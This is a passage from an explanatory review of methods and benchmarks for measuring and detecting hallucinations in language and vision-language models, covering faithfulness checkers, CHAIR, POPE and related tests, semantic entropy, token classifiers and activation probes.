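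Neither version handles inference across sentences well. Suppose an encyclopedia entry reads, "Varnholt graduated in 1944. She married two years later." The claim "Varnholt married in 1946" follows from the two sentences together but from neither alone, so every score in its column could be low. Laban and colleagues tried splitting the document into two-sentence blocks, but this raised the second version's accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

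Splitting both texts into sentences also mattered less with a better classifier. It raised the simpler version's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% when the classifier was trained on a single standard dataset. When the classifier was trained on an additional dataset, accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting.

### Comparing answers to questions

Another approach uses a model to write questions about the summary. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the document, and the metric compares the answers. For example, if the answer to "When did Varnholt graduate?" is 1946 in the summary but 1944 in the document, the metric detects an error.

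FEQA and QAGS, both from 2020, generate questions from the summary to test for content that the document doesn't support. Questions generated from the document instead test for content that the summary leaves out. QuestEval, from 2021, uses both kinds, so its score mixes faithfulness with coverage, and a perfectly faithful summary can score lower because it is brief.

Each of the three steps can go wrong. The question generator may write an ambiguous question, or no question about the false part of the text. The answering model may misread the document, and the comparison may treat "Aarhus" and "the Danish port of Aarhus" as different answers. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work about 73% of the time.

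Some errors can also go undetected when every answer matches. Suppose a summary states that Varnholt rejected a design that she actually approved. When asked "Who rejected the design?", a model reading the document may still answer "Varnholt" because hers is the only name near "design".

### Comparisons on shared data

Laban and colleagues tested both approaches on six human-labeled sets of news summaries. The share of faithful summaries ranged from 7% to 91%, so a checker that accepted everything would be highly accurate on one set and mostly wrong on another. They therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones. Accepting everything or guessing at random gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

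| Method | Balanced accuracy | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Look for names missing from the document | 56.8% | 55,900 |
| Entailment, whole document at once | 61.3% | 6,200 |
| FEQA | 58.7% | 34 |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 23 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 72.1% | 435 |
| SummaC, trained version | 74.4% | 433 |

The question-based methods were more than ten times slower than SummaC and less accurate on average. But QuestEval did best on one of the six sets and roughly tied with SummaC on another.

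TRUE, a 2022 comparison across 11 datasets, found that large entailment models and question-based methods both did well and complemented each other. In 2023, AggreFact pooled nine datasets and grouped the summaries by the kind of system that wrote them. It found that much of the apparent progress in metrics came from summaries by old systems, whose errors were easier to spot.

Results also depend on the choice of cut-off. Most of these methods produce a score, and the evaluator has to decide how high it must be for a summary to pass. Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate cut-off for each dataset. *MiniCheck* later tested the trained version of SummaC on ten other datasets with one fixed cut-off, and SummaC's balanced accuracy was only 62.1%. The change of data may also have affected this result, but an evaluator with a new kind of document and no labelled examples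 would likewise be using a cut-off that had not been tuned to the data.

### Small trained checkers

AlignScore (2023) is a 355-million-parameter model trained on 4.7 million examples of several related tasks. MiniCheck (2024) was trained on far fewer examples, which were designed to require combining facts from different sentences.

They made the examples in two ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "Varnholt married in 1946", one sentence could give the year she graduated and the other could say she married two years later. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences and supports the claim, and further versions that each leave one sentence out and so don't support it. In the second, GPT-4 summarises parts of real documents. They then delete sentences from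 those parts one at a time and check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

This produced 14,000 examples. The builders added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset and used them to train a model with 770 million parameters.

LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for testing systems that check claims against documents, combines ten datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims come from language models. They include summaries, answers based on search results, and statements matched with evidence after they were written. The test set contains about 13,000 claims.

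| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking all test claims |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck's average accuracy was within a percentage point of GPT-4's, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. But both models' accuracy varied widely between datasets. MiniCheck's was 86% on one set of claims and 59% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists. No checker scored above 60% on ExpertQA, so an evaluator who used any of them on specialist text would learn little.

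Even 75% accuracy is too low to measure a small hallucination rate directly. Suppose a document fails to support 10% of a model's sentences, and a checker correctly classifies 75% of the supported sentences and 75% of the unsupported ones. It will flag 7.5% of all sentences correctly and 22.5% wrongly, for a measured rate of 30%.

Rewriting claims to stand alone before checking them changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve accuracy for GPT-4 or MiniCheck. One likely reason is that the document is usually about the same subject as the claim, so a checker can guess who a pronoun like "she" refers to. Rewriting probably matters more when an evaluator has to search for the document first.

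LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* adds an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and a newer checker with 7 billion parameters, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. This checker ranked first, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Its developer, Bespoke Labs, reports a balanced accuracy of 77.4% and a response time of about 200 milliseconds.

Those large models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them, so a small checker may no longer beat the best large judge. Its cost advantage is more likely to have lasted. A small checker makes sense for screening thousands of short passages, while a large judge can read documents that are too long for many small models.

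Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) is another small checker that scores how well a source supports a generated text. Vectara uses it to produce its hallucination leaderboard. Bespoke Labs, a competitor, reports that HHEM 2.1 scores 71.8% on LLM-AggreFact, 5.6 points below Bespoke's own model. The scores from such models express confidence, so a score of 0.6 for a summary doesn't mean that the source supports 60% of its claims.

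### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google benchmark with longer documents and more varied requests. It has 1,719 prompts written by people, half of them kept private to make it harder to train models on the test. Each prompt contains a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one, a user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for people who do that job.

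Documents can be up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 24,000 words. But the average is 2,500 tokens, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on documents of a few pages.

A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This rewards responses that say very little. If a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, a model could answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this answer, but the answer gives none of the reasons. A model could score near 100% by answering every request this way.

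The benchmark therefore has a filter for responses that don't address the request. In the original version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each response. A response counts as a failure if all three judges find it inadequate. The filter lowered scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

The filter is lenient. It rejects a response only when all three judges agree that it is inadequate, so it can't catch more than the least sensitive judge does. In a test on 450 labelled responses, that judge appears to have caught only about a fifth of the inadequate ones. The filter removes the emptiest answers, but a model can probably still gain by being somewhat vague.

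The same three judges decided whether each response was faithful, and the benchmark averaged their scores. Using judges from different companies limits favouritism, since models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average. Averaging also evens out differences in strictness. The final scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the public prompts were 88% from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 83% from Claude and 79% from GPT-4o.

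Jacovi and colleagues chose the instructions for each judge model by comparing its verdicts with human labels on about 400 responses. With a template adapted from SimpleQA, GPT-4o marked 98% of the unfaithful responses as faithful, compared with 32% when it had to label each sentence separately. Its verdicts with the SimpleQA template still matched the human labels 84% of the time because most responses were faithful.

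*The FACTS Leaderboard* updated the benchmark in December 2025. It kept the prompts but changed the instructions and replaced the judges with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, after testing them on 320 other responses. The error rates below for these two judges are recalculated from the published results.

| Judge | Version | Unfaithful responses accepted | Faithful responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
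| GPT-4o | 1 | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 51% | 17% |

The two test sets differ, so small differences between the versions mean little, but the error rates are high in both versions. If 85% of a model's responses were faithful, the version 1 judges would report about 75%, 82% and 89%, in table order. The scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash show a similar pattern, so much of the spread between judges probably comes from how readily each one marks a response as faithful.

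These are some of the results for version 2:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). In the first published results for version 1, the best score was 83.6%, from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older model. The newer models are unlikely to be less faithful, so the drop probably comes from stricter judging. Version 2 also has no judge from Anthropic, which could slightly disadvantage Claude models. However, favouritism of about 3% wouldn't explain the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

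The judges' errors may also limit how high a score can go. If they rejected faithful responses as often as they did in the test, a model that was always faithful would score only about 78%, and GPT-5.2 would be just below that maximum. However, the test's error rates can't apply exactly to every model, because by the same calculation a model that was never faithful would score about 42% before the filter, and o4-mini scored well below that.

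## Checking descriptions of images

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. When it describes a photograph, the photograph is the source, so checking the description against it measures faithfulness. A photograph contains no sentences to compare with the description, so either people have to label its contents in advance or another model has to analyze it.

Suppose a photograph shows two red mugs to the left of a kettle marked "1.7 L". A description could mention a toaster that isn't there (an object error), call the mugs blue or count three of them (attribute errors), place them to the right of the kettle (a relation error), or read the mark as "1.5 L" (a text error). Early tests covered only object errors, and some researchers still test only these. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does so because object errors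 in captions have the clearest labels.

### CHAIR

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which consists of two rates:

CHAIRᵢ = mentioned objects that are absent from the image ÷ all mentioned objects

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention at least one absent object ÷ all captions

Two of their systems captioned the same photograph of a woman on the phone:

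| Caption | Objects mentioned | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| "A woman is talking on a cell phone." | person, cell phone | none |

The two captions mention five objects in total, one of which is not pictured, so CHAIRᵢ is 20%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIRₛ is 50%. CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, gave a higher score to the caption with the invented bench (0.87) than to the other caption (0.54).

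CHAIR uses a fixed list of the 80 kinds of object labeled in COCO, a large public set of photographs. A program matches the words of each caption to this list using synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the captions that people wrote for the image. Both are necessary because COCO labels dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table.

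The list doesn't include lamps, so a model could invent a lamp in every caption without affecting its score. Word matching also causes false alarms. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *THRONE* that CHAIR counts a "toilet seat" as a chair. It also counted "customers" as invented people when a description said only that a fruit display would appeal to them. Their own method uses language models to decide whether the description implies that each object is in the image. They estimate that this method judged hallucinations with 96% precision, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

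CHAIR also rewards short captions. A model could score a perfect 0% by naming one object correctly and writing "a natural scene" for every other image. A small change in the prompt can also change the score a lot. In *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one version of the model InstructBLIP wrote 105 words on average when asked to "Describe the image", but only 10 when asked to "Provide a description of the image". The share of named objects that were absent from the image fell from 15.1% with the first prompt to 3.7% with the second.

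The prompt can also change which model looks better. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), LLaVA had a lower CHAIRᵢ than MultiModal-GPT when the prompt asked for a "short caption" (10.5% against 11.1%), but a higher one when it asked for a "brief description" (18.8% against 18.2%).

Researchers still use CHAIR, but with different length limits. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) stops each description at 140 tokens, while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows 512. Their CHAIR scores are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

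### POPE

Li and colleagues proposed POPE to avoid these problems. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", so the length of a description no longer matters. The standard version uses 500 COCO images. For each image, it asks about three objects that are present and three that are absent, and it has three ways of choosing the absent ones:

- **Random:** any objects on the list that aren't in the image.
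- **Popular:** the objects that appear most often in the whole set of images.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with those in the image. A picture of a laptop might lead to a question about a mouse.

InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% with random objects, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that about half of the objects models invented in captions were among the ten most common in COCO.

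Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, which affects a model's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right). Suppose a model says "yes" to 90% of present objects and 5% of absent ones. If the evaluator asks about three of each, the model's precision is 95%. If the evaluator instead asks about all 80 possible objects, and three are present, precision falls to 41% because there are 77 chances for a false "yes". When Kaul and colleagues asked about every object, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%, and they concluded that POPE underestimates hallucination. But users don't ask about every possible object either, so the share of absent objects that get a "yes" is easier to interpret than precision.

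### The bias towards "yes"

Some models answer "yes" to almost everything. POPE's main score, F1, partly hides this. It combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of present objects that get a "yes":

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

Here is how three strategies that ignore the image would score:

| Strategy | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 66.7% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
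| Always answer "no" | 50% | 0% |

LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions. Its accuracy was only 50.8%, but readers could mistake its F1 of 67.0% for some ability to tell present objects from absent ones. Li and colleagues therefore also publish the share of "yes" answers.

Other models lean towards "no". Yan and colleagues rewrote POPE's questions in negative form, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL answered "yes" to 32.5% of the original questions and got 79.1% right. On the negative questions, it answered "yes" only 2.1% of the time and got 50.0% right. Across the models they tested, accuracy on the two versions correlated at only 0.36. Part of this may reflect trouble with negation rather than with images, but a model that favours one answer would produce the same pattern.

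### RePOPE

POPE takes its answer key from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabelled all 500 images by consensus. Of the "yes" answers in the key, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. COCO's annotators had, for example, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and missed people in the background. The ambiguous cases included questions that depended on whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

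Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. These are some of the results, averaged over the three ways of choosing absent objects:

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
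| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

A wrong "yes" in the answer key penalises a model for correctly saying "no". Most of the errors were of this kind, so the original key favoured models that readily said "yes". The top 12 models were also within 1.4 points of one another on POPE, so modest corrections reordered them.

The corrections matter most for the random version, where models make few mistakes. InternVL2.5-26B's false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111, so the old labels had missed nearly half of them. Even with better labels, the test is now too easy to tell good models apart, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend using harder sets alongside it.

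### Scoring free descriptions

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines descriptions and yes-or-no questions in one benchmark. It uses 1,004 images that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Annotators listed all the visible objects in each image, including the background. AMBER averages CHAIRᵢ over the responses and also measures coverage, the share of the listed objects that a description mentions. It also tracks how often models mention absent objects that annotators expected them to hallucinate.

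| Model (2023) | Mentioned objects that are absent | Responses with an absent object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4V made fewer errors per object but had more responses with an error, probably because it mentioned more objects.

AMBER's yes-or-no questions also cover attributes (state, number and action) and one relation, whether two objects are in direct contact. Its F1 measures how well models find the questions whose answer is "no", so always saying "yes" scores zero instead of 66.7%. Qwen-VL correctly said "no" to 84% of questions about absent objects and 79% of those with a wrong attribute, but to only 55% of those asking about contact between objects that weren't touching. GPT-4V scored about 90% on all three. Testing only contact misses other relation errors, such as swapping left and right.

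*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts claim-by-claim checking to images. ChatGPT first picks out the parts of an answer that describe the image, leaving out comments and reasoning. It then splits those descriptions into atomic facts about objects, colours, counts, relations and other properties. A vision-language model checks each fact against the image. As with FActScore, the score is the share of supported facts.

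FaithScore had a correlation of 0.48 with human judgments, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR and −0.09 for a version of ROUGE. The best checking model, LLaVA-1.5, gave the correct verdict on 85% of 1,380 facts. Jing and colleagues then used LLaVA-1.5 to score six models, including itself, and it came first with 85.7%. This result could be too favourable, because a model that misreads an image when describing it may misread it the same way when checking. Jing and colleagues also note that the score doesn't penalise answers for containing few facts, and suggest publishing the average answer length beside it.

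Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025), in *HalDec-Bench*, found that models that check descriptions also tend to accept sentences near the beginning of a response, whether or not these are correct. *HalluWord* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can find the individual hallucinated words in their own output.

Yan and colleagues built a successor to these tests, HQH, with 4,000 open questions, 500 on each of eight subjects: existence, count, colour, action, spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and text in the image. A judge first decides whether the main answer matches the stored one, then counts any other claims that contradict the image.

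| Model | Wrong main answer | Additional false claims per response | Responses with either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |

GLM-4V-9B gave the best main answers of the three but had the highest overall hallucination rate, because it added so many false details. The judge is given only text, not the image, so it could miss an invented detail that the text doesn't cover. But HQH's ratings of models stayed consistent when the researchers reworded its questions, with a correlation of 0.99.

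GPT-4V and GPT-4o are long out of date, and none of these benchmark papers tests the leading models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* is the closest recent evidence. Most wrong answers in it came from misread images, but this doesn't show how often current models describe an image incorrectly.

### Whether yes-or-no answers predict free descriptions

Li and colleagues thought that models' answers to POPE's questions matched what the models write in captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 objects, and only five of these appeared in its captions. But this is weak evidence, because most absent objects would never appear in a caption. MiniGPT-4 also answered "yes" about 93% of the objects it had mentioned, but many of those were presumably in the image.

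A better test is to ask a model about the objects it invented. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images. In one case, the model described a clock on the wall, then correctly said "no" when asked whether there was one. Removing every invented object that the model denied lowered CHAIRᵢ from 14.3% to 9.3% and CHAIRₛ from 49.0% to 36.0%. These figures imply that the model denied nearly two in five of its invented objects, errors that a yes-or-no test would miss.

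Kaul and colleagues compared how POPE and their own score for free descriptions ranked 11 models. The rank correlation was only 0.2, or 0.4 with the complete version of POPE. With so few models, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the two abilities may still be related. But the result gives no reason to use POPE instead of checking descriptions.

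### The tone of the prompt

In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether forceful prompts make models hallucinate more. They generated 800 images in which whatever the prompt asks about is meant to be absent or unreadable. Some show name badges whose text is blurred, nonsensical or missing, others show clocks or displays that give no valid time, and the rest show scenes that lack an expected object, such as a speaker without a microphone.

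Each image comes with five prompts. For an image of a badge, the mildest prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, and the strongest orders the model to provide the name immediately and without refusing. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that commit to an answer the image can't support, as determined by fixed rules. Separately, GPT-4o-mini scores each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an elaborate invention) without seeing the image.

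The researchers tested nine open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including these four:

| Model | Rate, mildest prompt | Rate, strongest prompt | Average score, mildest | Average score, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6% | 63.8% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1% | 41.8% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 37.6% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

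Gemma's rate peaked at 13.5% with the middle prompt, while InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% throughout. (The paper gives conflicting overall averages for some models, so the rates for individual prompts are a safer guide.)

The prompts differ in more than tone. The mildest badge prompt asks a yes-or-no question, while the others ask for a transcription. For missing objects, the two strongest prompts tell the model to treat reflections and fragments as evidence and to answer "present" when in doubt. A model that does so is following instructions, and it could give the same answer if the same instructions were worded politely.

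Some images are also faulty. An automatic check passed 717 of the 800 images, but the main results include all 800. In the category where a person's actions suggest the missing object, 22% of images failed the check. If the object is visible in some of these images, a correct answer of "present" counts as a hallucination.

Jiang and colleagues use the two measures to separate how often models hallucinate from how strongly they commit to a false answer. But the average score includes refusals, so it depends on both. A model that refuses 80% of the time (scoring 1) and invents elaborate details the other 20% (scoring 5) averages 1.8. So does a model that refuses 60% of the time and makes a hedged guess (scoring 3) the other 40%. Averaging only the hallucinated responses would give 5 for the first model and 3 for the second.

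## Detecting errors without looking up evidence

Finding evidence for every claim takes time, and sometimes there is none, so researchers have built detectors that flag probable hallucinations without a search. Some use only the model that wrote the text, for example by asking it the same question several times. Others learn from errors that people have labelled. Many trained detectors, such as HHEM and MiniCheck, still use a document that the user supplies.

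### Comparing several responses

A model that has learned a fact will usually state it the same way each time, while guesses tend to vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this difference to detect errors. It samples 20 more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original response with each sample. The most accurate of its five versions prompts a language model to check whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 5 of the 20 samples support scores 0.75.

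The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 1,908 sentences written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of them. SelfCheckGPT's precision in finding these errors, averaged over all cut-offs, was 93%, but flagging sentences at random would already give 73%. For finding accurate sentences, its average precision was 67%, compared with 27% for random selection. Scores based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave its own words reached at most 88% for errors and 54% for accurate sentences.

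When the researchers replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation with human scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so agreement between samples was a fairly good but incomplete substitute for evidence. Four samples worked almost as well as 20, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Their method samples ten answers to a question and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. The semantic entropy is

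SE = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ),

where *p*ₖ is the probability of group *k*. The simpler version of the method uses the share of sampled answers in each group. Suppose a model answers ten times when the invented engineer Ilse Varnholt graduated:

| Year given | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1946 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1943 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
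| **Total** | **10** | **1** | **0.90** |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if all of them gave 1944.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of open models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, entropy without grouping 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true 0.698.

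The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged an error.

For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions and sample new answers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that this works poorly for very small claims. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian and a writer, so a model can give several answers that are all true. They got better results by checking whether other sampled responses support the claim.

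One study tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, using FActScore's automatic check as ground truth. The best detector for each model had an AUROC of 0.73–0.80 on biographies but only 0.67–0.72 on science and geography.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose the model says 1946 all ten times. There is only one group, so the semantic entropy is 0. SelfCheckGPT also gives a score of 0, because every sample supports the false sentence. Neither method can tell this error from a fact the model has learned well, and taking more samples won't help. A model can repeat an error this consistently when its training data contain a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim semantic entropy only at answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

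Comparing answers would easily catch the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. But a hallucination rate based on agreement would miss most misconceptions. It would also fall if a new version of a model repeated the same wrong answer more consistently, even though users would see just as many false claims.

### RAGTruth and token classifiers

A trained detector can use other clues, but it needs examples. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data and reviews, and summarised news articles.

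Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response, and a third review followed when their marks differed considerably. They labelled each span as either a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as either evident or subtle. In one example, according to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. A model's response gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures, and the annotators marked this as an evident conflict.

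The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error, but only 78.8% on which spans were wrong. They counted true details missing from the source as errors, but flagged them so that other researchers could exclude them. Overall, 43% of responses contained at least one span marked as an error. On the everyday questions, 5% of GPT-4's responses did, compared with 52% for the smallest Llama 2 model.

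Some researchers reduce these span annotations to a single label for each response. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked span.

Token classifiers, such as LettuceDetect from 2025, process the source and the response together and give each token of the response a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above a cut-off form a span. If the source says that Varnholt graduated in 1944 and the response says "She graduated in 1946", a classifier might give "in" a probability of 0.10 and "1946" a probability of 0.95, and mark only the year. This takes one pass through a small model instead of generating 10 or 20 new responses. Niu and colleagues found that a Llama-2-13B model trained on RAGTruth was competitive with prompting GPT-4 to find the errors.

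### Probes on internal activations

As a model generates text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. To train one, researchers label many statements or answers as true or false, record the model's activations for each, and fit the classifier to predict the label. Azaria and Mitchell did this in 2023 with a small neural network.

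A probe needs only one response. It might also catch errors that a model repeats every time, because the activations could differ from those for a true answer even when the wording is equally confident. But it requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give for their best models. Belikova and Rykov add that such signals often work only for a particular architecture, layer or version.

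Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on the final activations of the models they studied. Its average AUROC was 0.687, well below the 0.790 for semantic entropy. They tested only one design, so this isn't strong evidence against probes in general.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published a study of which errors existing methods find. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, questions from SimpleQA and an older trivia set. When a model answered wrongly, they tried up to 30 rephrasings of the question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. They then sorted the errors into three types:

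- **Correctable:** at least one attempt produced the right answer.
- **Persistent:** every attempt produced a confident wrong answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt was right, and in at least one the model said that it was unsure or didn't know.

They call persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from one attempt to the next.

Kim and colleagues count only the correctable and persistent errors as hallucinations. They audited 91 papers published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from a source, and 4% as an inconsistency within a response. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on such a paper. All but one said researchers should distinguish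 hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

The researchers then re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They labelled the errors twice, first using only instructions that asked for a short answer, then with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The miss rates below are averages for seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty.

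| Type of error | Share, short answers only | Share, "I don't know" invited | Missed, short answers only | Missed, "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Persistent | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

On average, the detectors flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. Kim and colleagues conclude that a detector can appear effective just by catching answers that already warn the reader. The detectors varied widely, so this pattern may not hold for each one. Those that used internal activations were better at finding persistent errors than those that used the answer's wording or agreement between samples, which supports using probes.

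However, the conclusion seems too strong, because the labels describe a question rather than the answer the detector judged. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" turned most persistent errors into expressed uncertainty, but in those cases the model had apparently given a confident wrong answer to the original question. A detector that flags that answer has caught a false claim that would have misled a reader.

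Whether an error counts as correctable or persistent also depends on the number of attempts. A model that guesses with a 2% chance of being right has a 45% chance of getting at least one right answer in 30 independent tries, which would make the error count as correctable. In the study, Gemma answered the typical correctable question correctly on only 17% of rephrasings and Llama on 13%, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more rephrasings can only move errors from persistent to correctable. They recommend about ten, which gave mostly the same labels as 30.

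### Natural and synthetic errors

The errors used to train and test a detector can be natural, meaning that a model made them while doing an ordinary task, as in RAGTruth. They can also be synthetic, as in FAVA-Bench, which inserts factual errors into text, and HaluEval, which has a model write hallucinated answers on purpose. PsiloQA falls between the two, since it withholds the text needed to answer a question and collects the errors that models make.

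Synthetic errors are easy to produce, and a benchmark builder can include equal numbers of each type. But a detector may learn patterns specific to how the errors were made. If every inserted error replaces a name or a number, a detector can score well by flagging names and numbers more readily, and still miss a summary that changes "may" to "will". Belikova and Rykov, in their October 2026 review of detection benchmarks, warn that good results on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. They also note that more training on labelled examples often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but harder to use with other models, subjects or definitions.

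Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe became less accurate when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Semantic entropy needs no training on labelled errors, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Methods that need no training can still perform differently across subjects, as the drop from biographies to science and geography showed.

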